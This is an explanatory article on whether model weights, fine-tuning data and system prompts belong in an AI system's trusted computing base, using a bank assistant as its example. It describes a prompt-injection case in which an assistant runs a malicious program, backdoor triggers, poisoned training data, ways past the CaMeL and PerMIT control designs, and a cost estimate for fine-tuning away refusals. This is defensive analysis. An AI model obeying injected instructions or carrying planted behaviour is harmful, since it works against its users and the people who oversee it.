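# Protecting model weights, fine-tuning data and system prompts as part of the trusted computing base

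## What are a trusted computing base, weights, fine-tuning data and a system prompt?

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of components whose failure or compromise can break the system's security policy, the rules about who may read, change or use what. The idea comes from military computing in the 1970s, when the worry was an operating system that let one user read another's secrets. In a system that runs on a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece), much of what matters for safety depends on three newer components: the model's weights, fine-tuning data and system prompt. The weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine the model's behaviour. The fine-tuning data are the examples, ratings and reward signals that people use to adjust the model after its first large training run. The system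 prompt is a standing set of written instructions that the business operating the model places before the user's input. When a developer reports that a model refuses certain requests, the report applies to a model with particular weights and instructions. Anyone who can change either can make the report false, and so can anyone who can change the fine-tuning data before the model is trained on them.

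### The Orange Book's definition

The term "trusted computing base" dates back to at least November 1979. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a specification that the research organisation MITRE produced for the US military, used it for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. Some accounts credit the computer scientist John Rushby, who used it in 1981. The definition people usually quote comes from a US government standard for grading the security of commercial computers, nicknamed the Orange Book, which was published in August 1983 and revised in December 1985. The revised text (Department of Defense, 1985) defined the base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy.

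So there must first be a security policy, which the same glossary defines as the laws, rules and practices by which an organisation manages, protects and distributes sensitive information. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from the US standards agency, breaks such rules into a subject (something active, such as a running program), an object (something passive, such as a file) and the operations that the subject may perform on the object. A military rule might be that nobody without a clearance may read a classified file. A rule for a bank's AI assistant might be that it may read only the account of the customer who has logged in. What belongs to the base depends on the policy. Where a policy concerns things that only an application can interpret, the Department of Defense counted the relevant application software as part of the base, along with the parts of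 the operating system beneath it.

The enforcing part of the base goes back to a 1972 report for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson & Co., which introduced the reference monitor, an abstract gatekeeper that checks every attempt by a subject to reach an object. A real one has to be tamper-proof, has to run on every access, and has to be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Nibaldi described how some hardware of the time managed this for memory:

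1. Each running program sees its own private range of memory addresses.
2. When the program refers to an address, the processor looks up a descriptor, a short record of where that stretch of memory really starts, how long it is and whether the program may read or write it.
3. If the address runs past the end, or the program tries to write where it may only read, the processor aborts the operation.

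The software in the base only has to check and fill in the descriptors, and the hardware enforces them on every access. The mechanisms still need protection against tampering for as long as the system exists. Administrators also have to enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance, because even flawless mechanisms will let the wrong people in if the settings are wrong.

People argued early on about where the trusted computing base ends. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) recalls an online forum, opened in 1985, where government evaluators and computer makers disputed which parts of a product needed access controls. One entry from 1988 explained "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". That debate was about ordinary operating systems, and a similar, newer one is about whether a model can belong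 to the base.

### Trusted and trustworthy

A trusted component is one that the system depends on, while a trustworthy component is one that deserves that dependence. A night guard who holds the only keys to a warehouse is trusted, but if he sells copies of them, he is not trustworthy. NIST distinguishes the two by evidence. It treats trust as a belief, which people can hold about something that has not earned it, and trustworthiness as something that the component's makers have to demonstrate. Putting a component in the trusted computing base therefore means acknowledging a dependence that still has to be justified.

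That work is hard, and official certification does not guarantee that it is complete. The Orange Book graded products from D (minimal protection) up to A1 (verified design). By 1990, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached class B2 or better, largely because few customers wanted to buy such systems. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described the standard as an interim stage, and an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced it in 1999. By then independent researchers had begun to look for flaws in commercial products, and Lipner concludes that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones.

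This difficulty is the main reason why designers keep the base small. Nibaldi recommended leaving out every operation that is not strictly about security and having the hardware do as much of the protecting as it can. She acknowledged that designers sometimes include other software for speed, but discouraged it. The Department of Defense added that confidence falls as the amount of code in the base grows. Suppose, hypothetically, that each thousand lines of code has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that breaks the policy. The probability that a base has no such flaws is then 0.99^10, or about 90%, for 10,000 lines, but 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, for a million lines. Real flaws are neither independent nor evenly spread, but a larger base is still more likely to contain one. The benefit of a small base is that everything outside it can be arbitrarily buggy or hostile without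 breaking the policy.

### A bank, its suppliers and what each could lose

Consider a bank that wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their accounts. It licenses a copy of a model, fine-tunes the model on its own records of past conversations between customers and staff, writes a system prompt, and runs the result on machines that it rents. (Many businesses never hold a copy of the weights, because the developer runs the model for them and they send requests over the internet. This bank does hold one.)

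Five parties are involved. The developer is the company that trained the model. A data supplier is anyone who provides fine-tuning data, such as a contracting firm whose workers write and rate answers or, in the bank's case, the department that keeps the conversation records. The cloud operator owns and administers the rented machines. The deploying business is the bank, and the user is the customer who types a question. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a developer that serves its own chatbot from its own data centre is also the deploying business and the machine operator. The bank's arrangement is more awkward because nearly everyone in it depends on people who work for someone else.

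Security engineers classify what can go wrong by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. US federal law, as published on the government's govinfo site, defines all three terms.

**Confidentiality** means that only those authorised to see information can see it. If an administrator at the cloud operator copies the bank's weights to a private disk, confidentiality is lost, even though the assistant still works as before and nobody at the bank notices.

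**Integrity** means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Suppose a worker at a data supplier slips a few hundred false conversations into the fine-tuning data, so that the assistant learns to approve a certain kind of transfer without checking it. This is a failure of integrity even if nobody has stolen anything.

**Availability** means timely and reliable access. If someone deletes the only copy of the fine-tuned weights, customers get no answers until the bank retrains the model.

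Model weights can need integrity even when they don't need secrecy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but a bank that downloads them still needs to know that nobody altered the file on the way. Nibaldi passed on an observation by K. J. Biba, a researcher at MITRE, that integrity is the mirror image of secrecy. A secrecy rule stops information from flowing out of sensitive files into public ones, while an integrity rule stops material of doubtful origin from flowing into things that others rely on. Training a model creates this second kind of flow, because huge amounts of text from many outside people shape a file that a whole business depends on.

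### From first training to deployment

The developer starts with a neural network, a large grid of simple calculations whose weights are at first random numbers. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, and measures the error. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months over trillions of pieces of text. If the finished model has 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training, and somebody could steal any of these and have a usable model.

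A model fresh from this stage continues text well but is a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one by fine-tuning it. They train it further on sample questions with good answers, on people's ratings of which of two answers is better, and on reward signals, which are scores that a program or another model gives to its attempts. This produces a new set of weights of the same size as the old. The model does not need the fine-tuning data to run, but the data's influence is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights file which examples were used. Anyone who wants to check the data therefore has to do it before fine-tuning or keep a copy for later.

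The bank repeats this step on its own records, usually more cheaply. Instead of changing all the weights, it can freeze them and train an adapter, a small add-on set of weights. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Take one block of the model's weights, a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

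*W′ = W + BA*

in place of *W*. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but *B* and *A* together hold only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The adapter for a whole model may take up some tens or hundreds of megabytes, small enough for an email link. The bank can keep several adapters for one model and swap them, or add *BA* into *W* permanently, after which no separate adapter file remains. It would be a mistake to infer from the size of the file that the effect is small. An adapter can change how a model behaves across the board, so it needs the same protection as the weights that it modifies.

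At deployment, the rented machines load the weights and the adapter from storage into the memory of their chips. Encryption can protect the files in storage, but an ordinary chip must have the numbers decrypted to compute with them. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a machine, are an attempt to protect the numbers during computation. The system prompt is also supplied at deployment. It is plain text, perhaps a page or several, with instructions such as to answer only questions about the customer's own accounts, never give investment advice, and hand complaints to a person. For each request, the bank's software joins the system prompt to the customer's message and passes them to the model as one sequence. A change to the prompt takes effect at the next request because it requires no training, while a change to the fine-tuning data has no effect until somebody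 runs the training again.

| Step | Asset created or used | Form in storage | Who can touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Weights created | Large files of numbers, with checkpoints | The developer's researchers and engineers; whoever administers the training machines |
| Developer's fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data used, weights changed | Text records, tables of ratings, scoring code; new weights files | The same people, plus data suppliers |
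| Bank's fine-tuning | Bank's records used, adapter created | Text records; one small adapter file | The bank's data staff and engineers; any outside supplier; the cloud operator's administrators, if the run is on rented machines |
| Deployment | Weights, adapter and system prompt used | Files on disk and readable copies in chip memory; the prompt as text in source code or a settings file | The bank's engineers and product staff; the cloud operator's administrators; users, but only through what they type |

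### Hashes and signatures

The assistant's files pass through several organisations and disks before it answers its first customer. Two basic cryptographic tools help the bank tell whether the files arrived intact.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size, whether a one-page system prompt or 140 gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The bank can compute the hash of the weights it received and compare it with the hash the developer published. If they match, the bank's file is identical to the one the developer hashed. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the web page that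 lists its hash can make the two hashes match.

A digital signature deals with that gap. The developer holds two mathematically related keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives to everybody. To sign a file, the developer computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, a short string sent with the file. The bank uses the public key to check that the signature fits both the file and the developer's key. Nobody can produce a signature that passes without the private key, so an attacker who swaps the weights in transit cannot make the replacement look genuine. Tying a delivered copy to its master is an old idea. The Department of Defense's top class, A1, already required procedures to assure that the updates a customer received were exactly as the master copies specified. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private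 key signed this exact file. The signature will still pass if that person was a dishonest employee or if the file contains an adapter trained on false records.

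## Do weights, fine-tuning data and prompts belong in the trusted computing base?

A signature on a weights file is only worth checking if the wrong file could break the bank's security policy. The argument that it could, and that the same goes for the fine-tuning data and the system prompt, has three premises:

1. The trusted computing base contains every component whose failure or compromise can break the security policy.
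2. The policy depends on how the model behaves.
3. The weights, fine-tuning data and system prompt determine how the model behaves.

If these are all true, the weights, data and prompt belong in the base.

Premise 1 is nearly a definition. If a line in the system prompt is the only thing that stops the bank's assistant from giving investment advice, then the model and that line together are the mechanism that enforces the rule, even if they enforce it badly. So a model that answers questions about overdrafts can still be a "protection mechanism" in the Orange Book's sense. The Orange Book's provision for policies that only an application can interpret also covers this case.

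Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, because it is true of some policies and false of others. No database can enforce the rule against investment advice, but the bank's database can enforce, without any help from the model, the rule that the assistant may read only the logged-in customer's account. It accepts only requests that carry that customer's session and returns an error if the model requests another account.

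Premise 3 is roughly right but needs some care. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes criteria for what counts as part of a model. It includes the weights but excludes the system prompt, because a prompt contains no learned parameters. It adds that a prompt stored with the deployment settings can still be a core component of the *system*. A bank that protects only "the model" therefore leaves the system prompt unprotected, even though changing it can change the next answer. Other components affect behaviour too. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the assets of a model service, including definitions of the tools that the model can use and the decoding configuration (the settings that govern how software picks each next piece of text from the model's predictions).

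The user's message also affects the answer, but it doesn't belong in the trusted computing base because the policy has to hold whatever the user types.

### Trusted weights with untrusted output

A survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, applies this kind of test to AI agents, which are systems where a model chooses and calls tools such as a web browser or a payment function. They define the trusted computing base as the "components whose compromise undermines system security". On their list are:

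- the model's weights and the system prompt;
- the software that runs the tools and confines them;
- the storage for passwords and keys;
- the private document collections that the model can search, and the software that indexes them.

User inputs, external content and tool outputs are outside the base. But the same passage describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs the system must validate before acting on them. It seems odd to include the weights in the base and then distrust all their output.

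Both can be true, because an unaltered model can still produce a harmful output if an attacker wrote part of its input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular project. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the project's description, telling any AI that reads it to download and run a malicious program, and the assistant does so. Nobody has touched the weights, so protecting them better would not have helped, but a check on the output would have, such as a rule about which programs the assistant may run.

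Suppose somebody has altered the weights so that the assistant leaves a subtle security hole in the code it writes. The check on downloads doesn't catch this, because the flaw is in the code the user asked for. Because the weights are trusted but not fully trustworthy, the owner has to prevent changes to them and also check the assistant's output. Banks similarly verify who a new teller is and still require a second signature on a large withdrawal.

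Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition mentions only compromise. If failure counts too, as it does in premise 1, then an unaltered model that a customer talks into giving investment advice has also broken the policy. Putting the weights in the base therefore means accepting a large component that nobody has verified and that people regularly fool.

### The case for keeping the model outside

Shkolnikov (2026) takes the rival view in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, starting from that admission. Shkolnikov argues that a developer who gives a model a list of prohibitions is relying on the model to act as its own reference monitor. A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, always applied and open to complete analysis, and on this argument an instruction is none of these. Later text can override it, the model may fail to attend to it, and nobody can completely analyse a model with 70 billion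 weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no enforcement point between the system prompt, the user's input and outside documents, because all of them reach the model as tokens (pieces of text) in one sequence.

On this view, ordinary code should enforce the policy and the model should be outside the base. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the base consists of code that intercepts each action the model proposes, code that tracks where data came from, and a monitor that checks each action against the policy. The design makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning. *APPA* (2026), another design for controlling agents, places the model "entirely outside the TCB" and is designed so that its safety rules hold whatever the model does. Shkolnikov goes furthest and does not trust even the model's origin. A hostile supplier could train the model to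 evade the defences and would still gain no authority to act, because a separate program grants authority according to which channel an input arrived on. If that is right, somebody who replaced the bank's weights could control only what the assistant says.

#### CaMeL

The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is only supposed to read as data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to email her latest statement to her accountant, whose address is in his last message.

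1. A *privileged* model reads the customer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the message, extract the address, fetch the statement, send it.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter has a *quarantined* model read the message. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the message can't make it send anything, but it can make it return the wrong address.
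4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits the tags.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs a policy function that inspects the tags. The address came from an untrusted message, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the customer to approve it.

Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023. He acknowledges that it would have sent the document to whatever address the attacker supplied if the tags had not been there.

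According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Those checks matter most to a bank, because they catch the wrong address in step 5. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, cite a separate evaluation on dynamic tasks in which CaMeL's usefulness fell to zero. This isn't very surprising, since a plan written before the assistant has read anything will struggle with a task whose next step depends on what the assistant finds. Willison also worries that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that customers who see too many approval requests start to approve everything.

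Ordinary code can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking runs inside a retry loop that the tracking doesn't cover. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause enough retries can extract the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter, with security proofs that they checked by computer. An agent built on it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and was about as useful as CaMeL with its checks off. Moving enforcement into code makes it possible for the bank to verify that enforcement, but someone still has to do that work.

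CaMeL also leaves the user's prompt and the system prompt in the trusted computing base. Its threat model, which Nikolaou and colleagues adopt, treats both as trusted, so anyone who can edit the system prompt can influence the plan.

The privileged model's weights matter too. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks a plan before running it, and one of its example rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount derives from an untrusted source. Values that the privileged model writes directly into the program count as trusted, which is reasonable as long as the model has seen only trusted text. But if an attacker has altered the model's weights so that it writes the attacker's account number into every payment plan, the number is a constant with no untrusted source, and the rule allows the payment. Unless the bank adds another rule, such as allowing payments only to payees already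 on the customer's list, the privileged model's weights are part of the trusted computing base for payments.

#### PerMIT

PerMIT, which protects an agent's long-term memory, closes this gap. Its planning model receives untrusted text only as an opaque handle, a label that stands for the text without revealing it. When the model passes a literal value to a sensitive tool, the value must match, byte for byte, something the user typed or has already approved for that tool. Otherwise, the user sees the exact value and has to confirm it. If a model with altered weights made up an account number, the number would match nothing the user had typed or approved, so the user would get a chance to reject it.

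Jiang and colleagues list what their single-user design has to trust:

- the channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text and tool output;
- the list of tools, and which of them are sensitive;
- the interpreter;
- the confirmation display;
- the audit log.

The paper's list of trusted components includes no model. The paper describes its models as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign", and its main theorem about actions holds whatever strategy the planning model follows. In every run, the user either typed each value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it, exactly as displayed, for that tool. The proof was checked by computer.

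The theorem covers individual values, though, not how the model combines them. If a customer types instructions to pay the landlord £900 and the plumber £90, a model that swaps the amounts has still used only values that the customer typed, so the theorem holds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and class such mix-ups as a failure of usefulness outside their threat model. The theorem also doesn't cover the decision to call a tool. If the bank had a tool that froze all of a customer's cards and took no inputs, the model could call it at any time without violating the theorem. CaMeL has a similar limit. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that harmful combinations of individually permitted flows remain possible.

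PerMIT's gate can rely on a person, a language model or both for confirmation. If the bank uses a model, that model's weights are back in the trusted computing base, because the guarantee now depends on its judgement. In tests with four models as the agent, no attack succeeded when the agent's own model or either of two small Qwen models did the checking. But even a gate that accepted everything let through only 0 to 10% of attacks, so the tests could do little to distinguish a good checker from a mediocre one. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, has the same problem. Two of its filters are language models inside the trusted computing base, and the paper lists them among its limitations.

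### What the code cannot check

Designs like these work well for policies about actions. Code can reliably check whose account the assistant reads, who receives a payment and where a statement goes, because each check compares one value with another. If the bank swapped in a much worse model, the assistant would be less useful, but these policies would still be enforced.

Now a customer asks whether she should use her savings to pay off her mortgage early. The assistant calls no tools, or only looks up her balance, and then writes three paragraphs of advice, which may be sound or may subtly steer her towards an expensive product. An interpreter that checks payees can't detect the difference, because there is no payment to check. Nor can it detect a summary that omits an important charge, or verify the developer's claim that its model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, because in that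 case the harm is in the text itself. The bank can add a filter that reads the answers, but a filter that can distinguish good advice from bad is itself a model with weights.

Shkolnikov's results show the same division inside one system. He proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action by checking every case over a small, finite set of trust levels, but he can only measure how well the wording of the answers resists injected instructions. With an unmodified Gemma 4 26B, his defences raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered quality on clean inputs by about 4%. The share resisted was 87% when the attackers adapted to the defences. The proof still holds if the model changes, but the 94% figure applies only to that model with those prompts, and he says that a new model would need its prompts tuned again.

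Whether the weights belong in the base depends on the policy in question. The rival view is right about actions, and the bank should move every rule it can into code so that fewer rules depend on an unverifiable component. It still has to write those rules correctly, because *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* excludes from its guarantee any harm that the policy itself permits. For rules that can't move into code, such as those about the soundness of advice or what the assistant refuses to say, the bank relies on the weights and the system prompt for enforcement, whether or not it lists them as part of the base.

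### Fine-tuning data and Thompson's compiler

Fine-tuning data is harder to classify because the running assistant never reads it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun leave it off their list, although they include the software that indexes searchable documents and discuss attackers who tamper with training.

Computer security has faced this problem before with compilers. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the binary code that machines run, and it isn't present when the finished program runs, either. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why it still matters. He changed a compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added another that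 made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated its own source code. He translated the altered compiler once, installed the binary, and removed the changes from the source. From then on, clean compiler source still produced a bad compiler, which added the secret password to the login program even when that program's source was clean. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

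Training is also a build step. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposed scheme for recording what AI systems consist of, represents it as one, with bundles of training data and training code as inputs and weights as the output. If the weights belong in the base for some policy, and flawed inputs can produce flawed weights, then the inputs have to be right as well. But where code alone enforces a policy, as with Shkolnikov's authority to act, neither the weights nor the fine-tuning data are in the base for that policy.

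The analogy isn't exact, because the training program plays the part of the compiler and the data is closer to source code. Data is harder to inspect than source code, since nobody can read 50,000 conversations and work out what model they will produce, the way a programmer can read source code and work out what an uncompromised compiler would make of it. But bad training examples normally affect only the models trained on them, while Thompson's bug copied itself into every later compiler. That difference shrinks when developers use one model to write or grade the examples for the next.

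The fine-tuning data needs protection against tampering until training reads it, because the bank can't rely on tests of the finished weights to catch it. Researchers have repeatedly tampered with training data and produced models that still passed ordinary safety tests. If tests could catch all such tampering, the data could leave the trusted computing base as soon as the model passed.

### Three ways a safety claim fails

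A developer tests its model, finds that it refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud, and publishes the figure. The bank repeats the figure to its regulator. The claim can be wrong in three ways, even if everyone is honest about the test.

**The deployed system is not the tested one.** Suppose that the developer tested weights *W* with system prompt *P* and surrounding code *C*, which includes the decoding settings, the filters and the tools. The bank runs *W′*, *P′* and *C′*. The test result carries over only if

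*W′ = W*, *P′ = P* and *C′ = C*.

If any of these fails, the claim may still happen to be true, but the test no longer shows that it is.

This condition is strict, and the bank breaks it even without an attacker. It has trained an adapter, so its weights are *W + BA* rather than *W*, and it has written its own system prompt. The developer measured the 99% on a different system, so the bank needs to rerun the test on its own system. In practice, people assume that small changes don't matter much, which is often true but needs separate evidence.

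Zhou and colleagues define a looser condition, which they call service integrity, for customers who buy access to a model over the internet and never see the weights. Let *M\** be the model that the customer contracted for and *S* whatever the provider actually runs. For every input *x* in the customer's workload,

*D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε*,

where *D* measures how far apart the two systems' distributions of outputs are, and *ε* is a small tolerance. (Their full definition also requires honest billing.) Comparing files, where that is possible, settles whether the weights are identical. Estimating *D* requires a lot of sample answers, and rare differences can escape the sample. The subject has had little attention. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2% concentrate on whether the model behaves according to its policy. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability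 account for 13.3% between them.

**The tested system has a flaw that the tests miss.** Here *W′ = W*, every hash matches and every signature is valid, but the weights were already bad when the developer tested them. The worst version is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the customer's message. Suppose the phrase turns up by chance in one of every million ordinary messages, and the bank tests the assistant on 10,000 of them. The probability that the test includes the phrase is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. The attacker knows the phrase and can type it at any time.

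A published safety claim is often about a whole system: the model refuses most bad requests, a filter catches many of the rest, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. If somebody steals the weights, they can run the model with no filter, system prompt or staff, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing. The claim remains true of the developer's own service, but the broader claim that most people care about, that the model isn't helping anyone commit fraud, no longer holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that monitoring how people use a model has to cover every running copy, so the weights have to stay in a small number of places, under security strong enough to stop insiders.

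This also limits the rival view, because CaMeL's interpreter and PerMIT's gate protect people only where somebody runs them, and a stolen weights file includes neither. A developer that relies on outside code to keep a model safe has to keep the weights secret or assume that some copies will run without that code. A developer that publishes its weights has already accepted that some will, so it can make claims only about what the weights do by themselves.

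The table below matches claims to assets for the bank. It includes the payment-checking code for comparison, because the claim for that code holds whatever the weights are, as long as the code is correct and checks every payment.

| Asset | Property at stake | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapter | Integrity | The assistant explains fees correctly and refuses to help with fraud as often as it did in the bank's tests |
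| Weights and adapter | Confidentiality | Nobody runs this model without the filters and logs |
| Fine-tuning data | Integrity, above all until training has read it | The assistant has no planted behaviour that the tests missed |
| Fine-tuning data | Confidentiality | Customers' past conversations stay private |
| System prompt | Integrity | The assistant is under instructions to avoid investment advice and to hand complaints to a person |
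| System prompt | Confidentiality | Outsiders can't read the bank's internal instructions |
| Payment-checking code | Integrity | No payment goes to an account that the customer hasn't approved |

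## Which safety claims fail when weights are stolen or altered?

Theft breaks claims about who can use a model and under what safeguards, while alteration breaks claims about how the model behaves.

### What a thief leaves behind

The table below lists the safeguards that sit outside the weights file, and what becomes of each when somebody copies the file.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | With a stolen copy |
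|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Another program or model reads each request and answer and blocks dangerous ones | The thief doesn't install them |
| Account checks | The developer finds out who and where its customers are, and turns some away | The thief needs no account |
| Monitoring | Staff and software search the logs for suspicious patterns across many requests | Any logs are on the thief's machines |
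| Withdrawal of access | The developer closes the accounts of people who misuse the model | There is no account to close |
| Updates | The developer retrains the model when somebody finds a way around its refusals | The thief keeps the old version |

The developer can't recall the copy either. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but the numbers in a weights file work for anyone who has them, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Since copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not even learn of the theft. (A thief who takes an encrypted file without its key has nothing usable, so the theft that matters is of readable weights, or of the file and key together.)

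In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at the US research organisation RAND studied weight security, explained that model weights are an attractive target because training a model costs far more than running it. He cited estimates that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief also needs machines, some skill in machine learning and perhaps details of the model's architecture, but Nevo considered these minor compared with the cost of training.

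Stolen models go out of date. Nevo thought this mattered if the worry was which country would have the best models, though even then a theft might be worth years of progress. It matters much less if the worry is that somebody uses the model to do something terrible, because the stolen model can still do it after the developer releases a better one.

Theft can also invalidate a claim about privacy. Models memorise parts of their training data, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuned models reproduced training examples when prompted with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The bank fine-tuned its adapter on real customer conversations. If someone steals the adapter and the weights it modifies, the bank can't assume that those conversations are still private, even if the records never left its database.

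Claims about what a model is unable to do are more likely to remain true after its weights are stolen. If a developer shows that its model doesn't know enough to help with a weapon, the stolen copy won't know enough either, at least until the thief trains it further. If the developer has shown only that the model *refuses* to help, the claim depends on how hard the refusals are to remove.

### Removing refusals

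Nevo said that guardrails "don't really matter" once the weights are stolen, because people who have the weights can fine-tune the guardrails away. A model gets most of its abilities from its initial training and its refusals mostly from the much smaller fine-tuning stage. The thief can fine-tune the model again on examples in which the assistant does what the user asks.

A rough calculation shows how little computing this takes. Suppose the thief has a model with 70 billion weights and 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each, or 2 million tokens in total. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through the examples takes

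6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁶) = 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A modern AI chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 47 minutes for that. The model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so the thief would spread the work over several, but the total chip time would stay about the same. At a hypothetical rent of $3 per chip per hour, the work would cost less than $3.

That price covers only the computing, not failed attempts or the work of collecting examples, and it assumes that 5,000 examples are enough. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be under $250, a tiny fraction of what the thief saved by not training the model. A published refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined person with the weights can get the model to do, whether they stole the weights or downloaded them legally.

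### Copying a model's behaviour through its public interface

A competitor can get much of a model's value without taking the weights. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another:

1. The distiller sends a large number of prompts to the target model and records the answers.
2. The distiller fine-tunes a model of its own on those prompts and answers, so that it produces similar ones.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers use on their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. When outsiders do it against the developer's terms of use, people often call it theft, but the distiller gets an imperfect copy with different weights. The copy's quality depends on the answers the distiller collected and the model it started from. Unlike someone with stolen weights, the distiller also has to keep sending requests through the developer's filters, and the developer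 can close the account.

Weight security doesn't prevent distillation, even if the only data leaving the developer's building is answers to customers, because those answers are all a distiller needs. Limits on outbound data can slow the theft of a 140-gigabyte weight file, but a billion tokens of English text takes up only about 4 gigabytes, and customers are supposed to receive it.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The routes that they list are all kinds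 of customer access:

- the developers' own programming interfaces;
- cloud companies that resell the models;
- aggregators that obscure who is asking;
- a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get around the developers' regional restrictions;
- premium subscriptions that teams of engineers share.

When a developer blocks one route, the distillers' software switches to another automatically.

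This is difficult to stop partly because each account can look like ordinary use. According to Just Security, a journal of law and national security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three of these companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks. The pattern shows up only across many accounts, so NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare what they see. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

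TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind. Some of the warning's details are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, among the models it copied. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These look like errors of detail, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both described the same general pattern in February.

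Distillation undermines any claim that certain abilities are available only behind the developer's safeguards, because the copy has whatever safeguards its maker adds. It doesn't make the developer's claims about its own model false.

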